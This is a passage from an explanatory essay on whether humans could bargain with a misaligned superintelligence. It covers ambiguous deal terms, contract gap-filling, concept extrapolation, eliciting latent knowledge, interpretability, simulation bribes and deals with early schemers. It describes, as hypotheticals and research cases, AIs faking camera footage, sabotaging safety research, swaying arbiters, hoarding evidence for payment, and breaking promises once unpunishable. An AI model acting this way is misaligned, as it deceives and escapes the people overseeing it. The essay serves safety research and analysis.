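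The AI might also find the wrong copy of the QACI file. An attacker could plant copies elsewhere, along with people whose answers would suit the attacker. Leake and Persson try to prevent this by favouring the earliest place where the file appears. Arbital describes a related attack in which distant superintelligences simulate the AI so many times that it concludes it is probably in a simulation. It might then look for the signatories among the simulated people, whose opinions the simulators control.

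### Different ways of thinking it over

Once the AI has found the right people, what they would approve of may depend on how they reflect. Yudkowsky accepts that different reasonable starting procedures might lead to different final ones, though he also thinks they might all converge. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that choices that seem technical involve ethical ones. For example, a designer might leave hunger out of a model of someone's brain because hungry people are less generous and think less clearly, but the capacity to go hungry may be part of why people care about others' suffering. Over centuries of simulated thought, a small choice like this could make a large difference.

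Christiano's readers suggested that his simulated person, given an unlimited computer, might create attractive company and never finish the task, or grow resentful after years of confinement. Christiano added that the person would soon realise that the situation was hypothetical, and might come to care more about hypothetical people. Another reader worried that if human values are largely selfish, the simulated people would tell the AI to look after them instead of the biological humans. In that case, a signatory's simulated copy could give away the Earth that the signatory had bargained for.

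QACI's imagined days take place in an ordinary room, which should keep the person closer to normal. But errors can build up over a long chain. If each handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of corrupting the notes, the notes would stay intact through 10,000 handovers only about 37% of the time.

Reflection by a whole population also needs a rule for combining people's wishes, and a bad rule can be disastrous. Arbital reports an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one proposed rule, in which people negotiate knowing that if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person will become dictator. Suppose 99% of people would create a heaven worth 1 to the majority, and 1% sincerely want to create a hell worth −100 to the majority. The majority's expected value from failing to agree is then 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so they would do better to give the 1% every resource in exchange for not creating hell.

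The best reply is that the AI should act only on results that hold under every reasonable procedure. According to Arbital, nearly everyone would probably, on reflection, want not to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should enforce the first wish and let people choose their own toppings. A bargain for survival depends mostly on wishes like the first. But reasonable procedures may well give different answers about whether an upload preserves the person. If they do, the AI would have to leave the question open, which in practice means not uploading anyone without their consent.

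The humans could also limit distance, so that only conclusions they would readily accept today count. This would stop the AI from justifying something horrifying by appeal to their wiser selves. But a new ontology raises questions that today's humans could not answer without a long education, so under a tight limit the AI would get no answer from the pointer when it most needed one. Yudkowsky proposes a compromise that makes it easier for distant future selves to forbid things than to demand them. If there were an 80% chance that they would treasure cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, that would be a poor reason to feed people cheesecake, but a good reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes that exist.

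### What an open-ended promise costs

Yudkowsky, Christiano, and Leake and Persson all described goals that builders might give an AI. In a bargain, the AI has to agree to the pointer, and it may ask for more in return than it would for a fixed term.

In the earlier example, sparing Earth makes the AI give up a thousandth of its paperclips. Suppose that what it gets from the humans is worth a hundredth. It would gladly promise to spare Earth. A promise to do whatever the signatories would approve of on reflection is riskier. There might be a 90% chance that they would ask only for Earth, a 9% chance that they would want a tenth of everything and a 1% chance that they would want it all. The expected loss is then

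0.9 × 0.001 + 0.09 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199

or about twice what the AI gains, so it would refuse.

Whatever the humans turn out to want, the weighted sum limits the AI's loss to w/(1 − w) of A if H runs from 0 to 1, or about 0.0101 when w is 0.01. But this limit can hurt the humans. If their reflective selves give a score of 1 for getting a tenth of everything and 0 for anything less, the AI will refuse to give up that much. It will then turn Earth into paperclips too, because sparing Earth alone scores 0, whereas a more modest clause would have saved it.

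People who had reflected with full knowledge would presumably foresee this and ask for less. They might work out the most the AI would give up and ask for just under that, so the AI should expect to lose nearly w/(1 − w). It comes out ahead only if this loss is less than the 0.01 it gains, which requires w to be below about 0.0099. Saving Earth requires w to be above about 0.001. Any weight between these limits would suit both sides, so an open-ended term does not rule out a deal, provided that H keeps its scale and the AI knows how much it could lose.

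The parties might avoid the problem by agreeing before anyone knows the result. Arbital argues that people who disagree about values may still agree on a method, just as two physicists who dispute the mass of the electron can trust the same experiment. This could help humans settle on a common position, but it helps much less with a paperclip maximiser. Each physicist wants the true answer and expects the experiment to give it, whereas the AI has no reason to expect human reflection to favour paperclips. The AI may also predict the result better than the humans can, and agree only if it expects to give up little.

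The humans could ask for less by using the pointer only to choose between readings of a fixed term. The AI would promise to preserve Venice, and if "Venice" came to have several readings, it would have to follow the one the signatories would have chosen. The most it could lose is what the most demanding reading requires it to give up. An AI that already intended to keep the real city would lose nothing by accepting this rule. In the earlier example, however, the AI values its partners' business at 50, and keeping the real city means giving up 100. If it foresaw that it could one day keep a description of the city instead, it would sign the plain promise but refuse the version with the pointer. The humans would lose the deal, but they would learn that the AI won't commit to the real city while they still had something to withhold.

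## Can the agreement say how its terms are to be reread, and could humans check?

The parties to a bargain could agree in advance on what the AI must do when a term becomes ambiguous. People who write ordinary contracts can't list every future case either, and economists and lawyers have spent decades studying how they cope.

### Contracts with gaps

A *complete contract* would specify what each party owes the other in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that real contracts are usually incomplete. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 does not cover a hurricane destroying the crop or the peas arriving rotten. Such gaps can arise because nobody thought of the case, or because no court could check what had happened. A party may also notice a gap and keep quiet, because mentioning it would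 give away valuable information. An AI that expected the word "people" to become ambiguous would have the same reason to keep quiet.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot with a human worker. The robot has learned to carry boxes across an empty room, and its reward depends only on the boxes. If somebody puts a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over. A worker paid by the box walks round the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows her employer could charge her or sack her for breaking it, and she would feel bad about it too. Law and custom have added an *implied term* to her contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI needs to predict which actions a community would condemn, and to count that against those actions.

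This helps less in a bargain with a misaligned superintelligence, which could predict human disapproval very accurately without caring about it. Customs also take time to form. Those about who pays for a broken pot developed over thousands of years, and people have not had time to develop any about whether switching off an upload is murder.

Economists have a theory of who should decide what a contract doesn't cover. To get the most total value out of a partnership, the parties should give control to whichever of them makes the unwritten decisions that most affect that value. In a bargain with a superintelligence, that would soon be the AI. The total might well be larger if the AI interpreted every unclear term, but the humans could get none of it. So they have reason to accept a less productive deal that specifies how to fill the gaps.

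### Four rules for one clause

Suppose the AI has agreed to keep all people alive. When the parties sign, everybody has a body, and keeping all eight billion alive takes 100 units of resources a year. Then a million volunteers upload themselves without harming their bodies. An upload needs a thousandth of the resources a body does, so the AI could run all eight billion people as software for 0.1 units a year.

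"People" now has at least two readings. On the *bodily reading*, people are living human bodies, so the AI must go on spending 100 but may switch the uploads off. On the *mental reading*, people are human minds, so the AI may upload everyone and dispose of the bodies, but must keep the uploads running. The agreement could contain any of these rules:

| Rule | What happens to the uploads | Yearly cost to the AI |
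|---|---|---|
| Satisfy every live reading | They keep running | 100, plus whatever the uploads need |
| Keep the old behaviour until humans approve a new reading | Nothing protects them | 100 until approval, then perhaps 0.1 |
| Refer the doubt to an arbiter | The arbiter decides | About 70 on average, if the bodily reading has a 70% chance |
| Renegotiate at set dates | The parties decide | About 50, if the bodily reading applies until they agree and they split the savings |

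The figures and the application to a superintelligence are invented, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss renegotiation and completion by a third party as features of human contracts.

Satisfying every reading takes almost no extra resources at first, since a million uploads need only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit. But uploads can copy themselves, and eight trillion of them would double the total the AI must provide, so it would probably insist on a limit to copying before it signed. The rule also fails when readings conflict. Suppose a woman is dying, and the only scan available would destroy her brain. Scanning her is killing her on the bodily reading, while refusing to scan her is letting her die on the mental reading.

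A standstill avoids that dilemma, because the AI carries on as before. The humans would have little reason to hurry, and a ten-year delay would leave the AI 999 units worse off than uploading everybody at once. The uploads would suffer too, since the old behaviour included nothing about them. A better version would forbid anything hard to undo, including switching off an upload. Either way, the AI has to decide what counts as carrying on. If it has always supplied vaccines, it is unclear whether supplying a gene therapy that makes people immune to everything would count.

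An arbiter could answer such questions as they arise. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that humans might even be able to judge how closely a machine's goals match theirs by how willing it is to ask for their input, because a badly aligned machine loses more when it is overruled. They also note that a machine could exploit this by asking only about decisions where it has little to lose. For example, the AI might refer a hundred questions about the uploads' property rights to the arbiter but decide by itself that there was no doubt about the bodies. Humans would therefore need the right to refer questions too. They would also have to settle who appoints the arbiter and, if "the people" do, whether uploads get a vote.

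If the terms are renegotiated, the date matters less than what happens if the talks fail. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an original contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over its replacement. If the bodily reading applies until both sides agree otherwise, the AI can save 99.9 units a year by getting people to accept uploading, but it has to give them something in return. If they split the savings equally, the AI would spend about 50 units a year. If the AI may choose the reading when talks fail, it doesn't need the humans' consent and spends 0.1. If the whole agreement lapses, the AI owes nothing, and the humans start again with whatever leverage they still have.

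A sensible clause would combine the rules. The AI would satisfy every reading while an arbiter considered the question, and the dying woman could decide for herself. Any renegotiation would have to leave everyone with their original protection if it failed.

### Teaching an AI to notice the alternatives

None of these rules works if the AI settles on one reading without noticing the others. Stuart Armstrong calls it *model splintering* when a change of model or circumstances leaves an old concept without a clear meaning. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the concept safely to the new situation. Armstrong thinks an AI should become more cautious when a goal splinters, and that this is also the best time for it to ask humans for guidance.

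In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of this idea in a video game where a character runs past lava and monsters to reach a coin. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. In the test levels the coin was in random places. An agent trained in the ordinary way got it in 59.1% of them, barely more than the 55.5% for a character that always moved right. In one level the agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall while the coin lay behind it.

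Another agent used ACE, a proprietary algorithm from the company Aligned AI. It explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and produced two candidate goals, which matched "go right" and "get the coin". An agent that pursued the average of the two got the coin in 65.4% of levels. When a human instead picked the right goal after seeing one picture illustrating each, the figure rose to 71.7%. Pursuing both goals added about six percentage points, and a single answer from a human added about six more, which is some support for combining the rules.

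How does ACE find the alternatives? Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version that sorts images and text:

1. Train two classifiers on the same labelled examples, so that both give the right answers there.
2. Show them new examples without labels, and find the ones they disagree about most.
3. Train them to disagree more confidently about those examples, while leaving the others alone.

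One test used photographs in which the type of bird usually matched the background. The labels described only the birds, but one of two classifiers learned to identify the bird with 92.8% accuracy and the other learned to identify the background with 90.7% accuracy. A classifier trained in the ordinary way identified the bird with 84.7% accuracy.

The method must assume a minimum share of new cases in which the readings differ, and it performs poorly if it assumes too large a share. Daniels and colleagues also warn that classifiers may learn to disagree about something irrelevant. For a bargain, the greater difficulty is that ACE needs examples of the new situation. It could not have found the two readings of "people" before anybody had some idea what uploads would be like.

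Averaging the readings is also weaker than satisfying every one. In the Venice example, averaging the three readings saved the real city only if H had more than about 73% of the weight. If H were instead the lowest of the three scores, a copy or a description would score 0, and the AI would keep the real city once H had about half the weight. With a small weight, the AI would still keep only the description. The rule would have to be a firm constraint, or the humans would need a very large share of the AI's goals.

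Armstrong also warns about rereading a term in stages. Suppose the AI's first examples are all red cubes and blue eggs, and it notices only colour, so it learns to count red objects. When it later starts to notice shape, it already has a rule about red objects and sees no reason to question it. If it had gone back to the original examples, it would have seen that the humans might have meant cubes. An agreement could therefore preserve the cases that the signatories had in mind, and require the AI to test every new reading against those cases as well as the last approved reading. Otherwise the meaning of "people" could change a great deal through a series of steps that each looked harmless.

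### Who tells the humans?

Like a change to the AI's goals, a rereading can reassure people only if they can see it, and even with the code in front of them, the humans might not understand what H now refers to. They could ask the AI, but they may not be able to tell an honest answer from one that is merely reassuring.

*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a paper from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this problem with an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted footage looks good to humans. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The AI must have represented the swap somehow, or it could not have predicted the footage. The researchers therefore want to train a *reporter*, an extra part of the system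 that answers questions using the AI's internal calculations.

Humans can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly in training. A *direct translator* works out what the AI's model implies about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the footage. When the AI finds a deception that no human could spot, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the training cases make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it copies those mistakes.

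Extra cameras might help for a while, but a more capable AI could find ways to fool them too. Searching for any map that connects the AI's model to the human one isn't enough either. According to *Prizes for ELK proposals*, such a search might find the human simulator, since it also translates every observation correctly. This is a reason to be cautious about methods like de Blanc's, which choose a map by how well it preserves predictions.

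Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary with the AI's internal state, because a human simulator uses only the plan and the footage. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter could use the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose between stories that fit the footage. Its answers would then vary as required without revealing what the AI knew.

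Researchers have had more success with the narrower task of detecting falsified measurements. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* presents this task as a special case of the problem, and probably the most important one that researchers can make progress on. Daniels and colleagues tried ACE on two of the paper's tests, using language models with 350 million and a billion parameters. They scored each method by how often it would rank a real success above a faked one. The best method, which looked for signs of tampering inside the model, scored 98.5% on a version of the diamond vault and 96.1% on a set of stories. ACE came within a percentage point of it on the vault, without seeing any of the measurements that might have been falsified. The models were tiny and were not acting to deceive their inspectors, so the scores are weak evidence about a superintelligence.

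### The mirror-image dog

Even an honest reporter could face cases that human concepts don't cover. Some researchers have raised this objection to *automated ontology identification*, which would use human answers to easy questions to find the right translation for hard ones. They ask for a guarantee that the reporter never answers yes when the truth is no, and that it answers yes in at least one case beyond the easy questions. Humans could then add that case to the easy ones and run the method again. If they could always repeat this, the answers might eventually cover every case, including those where people would have to rethink the concept.

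Their example is an operation that turns a dog into its own mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog's organs all work, but it starves because it cannot live on ordinary food. A reporter should not report that this dog is healthy, but it can safely report that a mirror-image diamond is still in the vault. Getting both answers right seems to require information about what people value in dogs and in diamonds. The reporter was trained only on answers to factual questions, so it is unclear where that information would come from.

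Critics reply that the reporter can say "ambiguous", so the AI could choose plans with clearly good outcomes and never settle the borderline cases. They also object that the argument starts with questions that have objective answers and ends with questions that may not. The researchers respond that knowing when to say "ambiguous" already takes some knowledge of human values. Somebody who had never heard of mirror-image molecules, for example, would see a healthy dog rather than an ambiguous case. The researchers have not proved that automated ontology identification is impossible, or that repeating the method would reach every case.

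The critics are right that a bargain doesn't need an answer to everything. The humans could ask narrow questions, such as whether the heart Anna was born with is still beating, and decide for themselves what the answers mean for "people". If an answer was "ambiguous", they could stop and call the arbiter. But as the mirror-image dog example shows, this would fail if the AI made a change whose importance the humans didn't understand and every question they thought to ask had a reassuring answer.

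### Reading the AI directly

The humans might not need a reporter if they could read the AI's internal workings. *Mechanistic interpretability* tries to do this for neural networks. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a 2026 blog post, reports that researchers had some success in 2023 in mapping concepts to combinations of neurons, called *features*, but that by 2024 and 2025 different teams were producing different maps of the same model. A feature that seemed to mean "God" might respond to anything vaguely awe-inspiring, or to text with no obvious connection. In practical uses such as lie detection, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

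Some researchers have set less ambitious goals. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes turning to safety-related tasks on which the team can test its methods using today's models. This approach is more useful to engineers who want to improve the next model than to people who need to know what a superintelligence means by "person" before anybody can test the answer.

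The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *I Can See Everything* that Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, reported much more encouraging results in 2026. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neuron responses in the language model Qwen3-32B had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and only 2–4% remained unexplained. Results were similar in larger models. Mowshowitz considers the work important but does not expect it to solve interpretability soon. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay about the same result, describes the field as "very far from being solved" and says Cammarata may be right about neurons but wrong about the implications.

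Researchers had long described a neuron in an image model as responding to cats and cars, which looked like an arbitrary pairing. Cammarata looked at the pictures again and saw that it responds to V shapes. This is encouraging for a bargain because the network's concept was simple, but worrying because people had missed it while looking for a familiar kind of object. An inspector of a superintelligence might likewise find something that responded to every living person and label it "person", when the AI's concept was closer to "thing that answers when spoken to". The label would fit every case until the AI began replacing people with chatbots, which also answer when spoken to.

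### The stronger party

Suppose all the checks work, and the question of the uploads reaches a human arbiter who has a 70% chance of choosing the bodily reading. If the AI can lower that chance to 20% by devoting 5 units a year to persuasion, its expected loss falls from about 70 to about 25. It could do this without lying, for example by first referring the case of dying patients who beg to be uploaded. If the arbiter ruled that these patients survived as software, the AI could cite the ruling when it proposed to upload everyone else. A joint panel would be harder to sway, but its human members would still depend on the AI to explain the new ontology.

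The AI could also ignore the ruling. The arbiter would have *formal authority*, the right to decide, but not *real authority*, the capacity to put a decision into effect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use this distinction, which comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole.

The history of American treaties shows how much this matters. In the 1850s, tribes in what is now Washington State gave up most of their land but kept the right to fish at their usual places "in common with" settlers. Later, when other people were catching most of the salmon, the state argued that this phrase gave the tribes only an equal chance to fish. In 1979 the US Supreme Court read the words as the tribes would have understood them, and held that the tribes were entitled to up to half the catch. Federal courts enforced that ruling. But when the same court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force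 on Cherokee land, Georgia defied it and the federal government did not step in. In 1838 soldiers drove most of the Cherokee out.

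## Does the wording matter if the AI would break the deal anyway?

Better wording would not have saved the Cherokee, because Georgia understood the ruling and ignored it. A superintelligence could do the same with a perfectly drafted deal, so how much the wording matters depends on how likely the AI is to keep the deal.

### The case for expecting a breach

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the bluntest argument that the AI would break the deal. In its example, humans can still shut down a young AI that cares nothing for them. They let it grow into a superintelligence, and in return it agrees to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful.

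People sometimes keep promises to others who can no longer help or hurt them. The usual explanation is that our ancestors benefited from a good reputation, and a dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to work out when cheating was safe. Training an AI is a different process and would probably produce different shortcuts. The AI might keep promises when this served its goals and have no reluctance to break them otherwise. It would also have no practical reason to keep its side of a deal, since nobody can punish a superintelligence.

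Suppose an AI is still weak, and a reckless company is two months away from building a rival AI that would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The first AI would gain a great deal from making a binding promise to humans, and it might be able to make one. But the humans couldn't tell a binding promise from a lie or an honest mistake.

Used-car buyers face a similar problem. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer, a broken one is worth nothing, and the seller wants $8,000. If sellers picked their cars at random, it would make sense to buy whenever more than 80% of the cars worked. But a seller who notices that the buyer can't tell the difference will bring out a broken one. An AI might likewise keep its deals only with parties that can check whether it plans to. It could offer humans tools for reading its mind, but the humans would have to trust those tools.

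Two superintelligences might be better able to make a deal they can both rely on. Researchers at the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work wrote programs that read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Any two FairBots cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. Humans cannot read an AI this way, and they would also need to predict what kind of superintelligence it would become.

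### What "keeping the deal" could come to mean

Developers could try to train an AI to value keeping deals for its own sake. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, the resulting value would have about as much to do with keeping deals as ice cream has to do with reproduction. People evolved a taste for sugar and fat because foods rich in them helped our ancestors survive and have children. That taste now leads people to eat ice cream, which does little to help them do either.

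As a hypothetical example, an AI trained on completed deals might come to value the moment when the other party says it is satisfied. As a superintelligence, it could build billions of simple programs that ask for trivial favours and then thank it. It would be extremely reliable at keeping deals by its own standards, but it might have no interest in an old agreement with humans.

A bargain relies on at least two concepts that can shift: the thing the AI agrees to protect and the obligation to honour agreements. Even a perfect definition of "Earth" won't help if the AI's idea of honouring an agreement changes. A clause requiring the AI to keep the agreement doesn't solve this, because the AI still has to interpret "keep". An AI that has modified its goals to include protecting Earth is less exposed to the second shift, because it values Earth itself and need not care about promises.

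*If Anyone Builds It* treats a bad result as almost certain, but an analogy can't establish that. Training sometimes carries over to unfamiliar situations, as it did when Claude models learned from explanations of good behaviour. Nobody has tested whether it would carry over to a superintelligence.

### Would a different decision theory help?

Some people hope that a superintelligence would repay humans because of the way it makes decisions. Under certain decision theories, an agent should follow the policy that others would have rewarded it for having, even after it has received the reward. If humans built the AI only because they foresaw that it would repay them, repaying them is part of the policy that got it built.

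Soares accepts this logic but thinks it gives humans very little. The AI honors the deal only if doing so gets it more of what it wants, so the humans' decision must have depended on what the AI would do later. Suppose the humans release any AI that looks 60% likely to honor the deal. If two AIs look identical to them but only one would honor the deal, they release both, and the one that breaks it keeps everything. A superintelligence could look back, see that the humans were guessing, and conclude that its choice had no effect on their guess.

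Soares also argues that humans who could read an AI's mind well enough to bargain with it could probably build one that helped people without a bargain. They would have to confirm that the AI had the exact concept they meant and that its commitment bound its whole mind. His conclusion doesn't quite follow, because checking something can be much easier than making it, as with a mathematical proof. But people with that ability could at least demand better terms. Soares suggests that they could keep the AI switched off unless it designed a helpful successor that passed their checks, and offer it a thousandth of the universe as payment.

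### Ten planets for one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes a reward that would not require today's humans to work out what an AI is thinking. A civilisation like ours might build a superintelligence that shares its values, and come to control many galaxies. The civilisation could then run convincing simulations of worlds that are about to lose control of an AI. If a simulated AI took over but changed its own code so that it would never harm humans, and would leave them free on Earth for at least a billion years, the simulators would give it ten real planets. The AI would have to make the change before becoming much more intelligent or testing whether its world is real. Otherwise, the most it could expect is a server to run on.

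An AI that has just taken over the real world might not be able to rule out that it is in one of these simulations. If it thinks the probability that it is in one is p, sparing Earth gains it ten planets with probability p and loses it one with probability 1 − p. A paperclip maximiser should therefore spare Earth if 10p > 1 − p, or when p is above one eleventh (about 9%).

Matolcsi thinks this arrangement avoids having to define what humans want. The AI only has to predict what the simulators would reward, much as it learned during training to predict what people would approve of. To help it, Matolcsi has published the rewards he would give. The AI would get ten planets for leaving people physically alive and free, with a deduction for anyone it kills while taking over. It would get two if it killed everyone but ran them as software, and the simulators were satisfied that the copies had similar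 experiences.

These rates could determine which reading of "sparing humans" the AI chooses. Suppose that uploading everyone costs it practically nothing. Uploading is then worth 2p planets, while leaving people on Earth is worth 10p − (1 − p). Leaving them on Earth is worth more only if p is above one ninth, or about 11%. At a probability of 10%, uploading is worth 0.2 planets and leaving people alone is worth 0.1, so the AI would upload everyone. Doubling the larger reward to twenty planets would lower the threshold to about 5%. (These calculations are an inference from Matolcsi's rates.)

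The AI's incentive to keep the deal disappears once it has learned enough to be sure its world is real. After that, only the change to its code protects anyone, and "never harm humans" has to keep its meaning through every later change in the AI's world model. But the simulators would check how well the rule bound the AI and its successors, so the young AI would have a reason to write the most durable rule it could. An AI bargaining with ordinary humans may instead gain by agreeing to words it expects to fail.

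One reader objected that a victorious AI could run simulations too. If it ran enough of them, a young AI would no longer have much reason to think that friendly humans were running any simulation it might be in. Matolcsi replied that the rewards would take up most of the resources, and that humans would commit more than the AI because some people would give up many planets to save Earth, while a paperclip maximiser would not.

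Soares doubted that the survivors would have enough resources to save everyone. There might be very few of them and a great many doomed civilisations, and other AIs would be making competing offers. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in the same discussion that a hundred-millionth of the AI's expected resources should be enough to stop it from killing humans. He guessed that naturally evolved species might control half of everything. If they controlled only a thousandth, they would need to give up only a hundred-thousandth of what they had.

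Earth's sunlight is less than a billionth of the Sun's output, but sparing the planet could also slow the AI's expansion into space. The fastest way to expand might be to turn Earth into a factory, and some distant galaxies move permanently out of reach every year. Using estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, Matolcsi calculates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could reach. He thinks survivors would readily offer ten times as much. By these estimates, the offer would more than make up for the delay, but they don't show that an AI would take the simulations seriously enough to give up a planet.

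### Restraint without a promise

In Thompson's economic model, a superintelligence has reasons for restraint that involve neither honour nor simulations. For example, it may expect to tax people for years, or people may refuse to produce a surplus until it pays. In the second case, suppose ignoring humans is worth 80 to the AI and their goods would be worth 100 on delivery. The AI will pay if waiting for the goods reduces their value to it by no more than a fifth.

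This kind of restraint does not depend on what "human" or "welfare" means. Thompson accepts that taxing what people produce could amount to slavery, with the AI providing food, healthcare and education if these increased output. Under the model, the AI would have no reason to support people who had stopped producing anything it wanted.

Thompson ends with a case in which the wording does matter. An AI that needs nothing from humans might still harm them as a side effect, as a factory does when it pollutes a river. Thompson suggests that humans could pay the AI to stop, as long as defining and enforcing the terms did not cost too much. But it is hard to see what they could pay with if the AI needed nothing they had.

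### How much is better wording worth?

Let k be the probability that the AI keeps the deal, meaning that it never openly breaks it. Let s be the probability that the term still protects people if the AI does keep the deal. The probability that the bargain protects them is then k × s. The following numbers are illustrative:

| | Term survives with probability 0.4 | Term survives with probability 0.8 | Gain from better wording |
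|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps the deal with probability 0.1 | 4% | 8% | 4 percentage points |
| AI keeps the deal with probability 0.9 | 36% | 72% | 36 percentage points |

The same improvement in wording helps nine times as much when the AI is likely to keep the deal as when it is unlikely to. If the AI is certain to break the deal, the improvement doesn't help at all. But wording still matters if the AI has only a 1% chance of keeping the deal. Better wording would then raise the chance that humanity survives by 0.4 percentage points, which for eight billion people is equivalent to saving 32 million lives on average.

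The two probabilities may also affect each other. As with the promise to preserve Venice, an AI may keep a loosely worded deal and break a strict one. If better wording raised s from 0.4 to 0.8 but lowered k from 0.9 to 0.4, the chance that people are protected would fall from 36% to 32%. Humans would do best to tighten the wording if the AI wants to keep the bargain for its own sake, or if they can still make the AI worse off for breaking it.

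### Deals that end soon

Much of the recent work on deals avoids relying on a superintelligence's promises. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* discusses bargaining with AIs that have misaligned goals but are too weak to take over. A *schemer* is an AI that hides such goals and acts strategically to advance them. In an imagined example set in March 2028, a company relies on a schemer for nearly all its software engineering. The AI sabotages safety research without being caught, and a more capable successor later takes over.

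A deal might have prevented this. The company would donate money to a foundation that looked after the AI's interests. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop its sabotage and report any security flaws it knew about. The AI would have little to lose, because it had almost no chance of controlling the future, and its successor would probably have different goals.

Terms like these don't have to keep their meaning after the AI's world model changes. A security flaw is a fault in existing software, and engineers can check a report of one while everyone still agrees on what "flaw" means. In *Notes on cooperating with unaligned AIs*, Lukas Finnveden, an analyst at Redwood Research, expects most of the benefit to come from this kind of information, especially about how misaligned the models are. Small, prompt payments are also easier for an AI to trust, since a company may find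 it simpler to arrange them than to fake all the evidence for them.

Large promises about the distant future are harder to believe. Finnveden imagines humans offering an AI half of all future resources. If there is a 50% chance that they will pay, and the AI halves that figure because it can't fully trust the evidence, it values the offer at 12.5% of all future resources. That might dissuade it from a takeover attempt with a 10% chance of success, but the humans would have promised away half of those resources. In a rough calculation meant as a starting point for discussion, Finnveden estimates that a company that pledged 10% of its shares to pay AIs might reduce the risk of a takeover by about 0.14 percentage points.

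Some proposed deals last longer. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo describes AIs promising to be "safe and useful" for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028. Humans would pay them later if they can verify that the AIs complied. "Safe" is much vaguer than "report the security flaws you know about", and the reference page *Dealmaking (AI)* lists what should count as compliance as an open question. A fixed term limits how much the AI's world model can change before its obligations end, though two years is a long time at the current pace of AI development.

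Value drift is another reason to keep deals short. An AI could make a promise sincerely, but its goals could change after it thinks about them further or talks to other copies of itself, and it may no longer want to keep the promise. *If Anyone Builds It* compares this to growing up, since most adults do not feel bound by promises they made when they were four. With erosion, the AI may still want to keep its promise but protect the wrong thing.

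People's values also change over time. One critic compared Matolcsi's pledge of planets to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would keep a childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of the money on action figures.

An AI could try to settle its values before signing, but becoming a superintelligence might change them. The parties could instead make short-term deals and renew them after checking what the AI now wanted. Each renewal would also let them replace any words that had become ambiguous. This would work only while both sides still had something to offer each other.

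### What a short deal cannot buy

Early deals still contain some lasting terms, but mostly on the human side. Redwood Research expects most of the payment to stay in escrow until society is stable and better tools can show whether the AI kept its word. Investigators would then have to decide what had counted as sabotage, and the foundation would have to decide what the AI's interests were. A future superintelligence could settle the exact terms by working out what an ideal negotiation would have produced. This arrangement is a pointer like the ones humans might use to protect themselves, but here the early AI has to trust it.

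The AI also has to believe that the offer is real. Researchers often test models in invented situations, so a model might reasonably suspect that a deal is another test. Transformer reports a proposal for companies to attach a credible "honest" tag to genuine offers and to compensate AIs that they deceive during safety tests. Even a genuine offer could backfire. If a company paid $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, an AI might scheme more and save the evidence to collect the payments.

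A short deal cannot reliably protect humans from a takeover. An AI could report three security flaws and hold back a fourth to use later, and Transformer notes that a promise not to kill people seems impossible to verify. Humans also cannot be sure of getting the AI's best work on problems where they cannot judge the answers. Better tools might let them check the work years later, but by then they could have relied on it.

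An early AI also cannot make promises for its successors. If the early AI proves that it is misaligned, the company might delay the next model or train it differently, and humans might never have to bargain with a superintelligence. If the company built the next model anyway, humans would have to negotiate "leave Earth alone" with an AI that needed much less from them.
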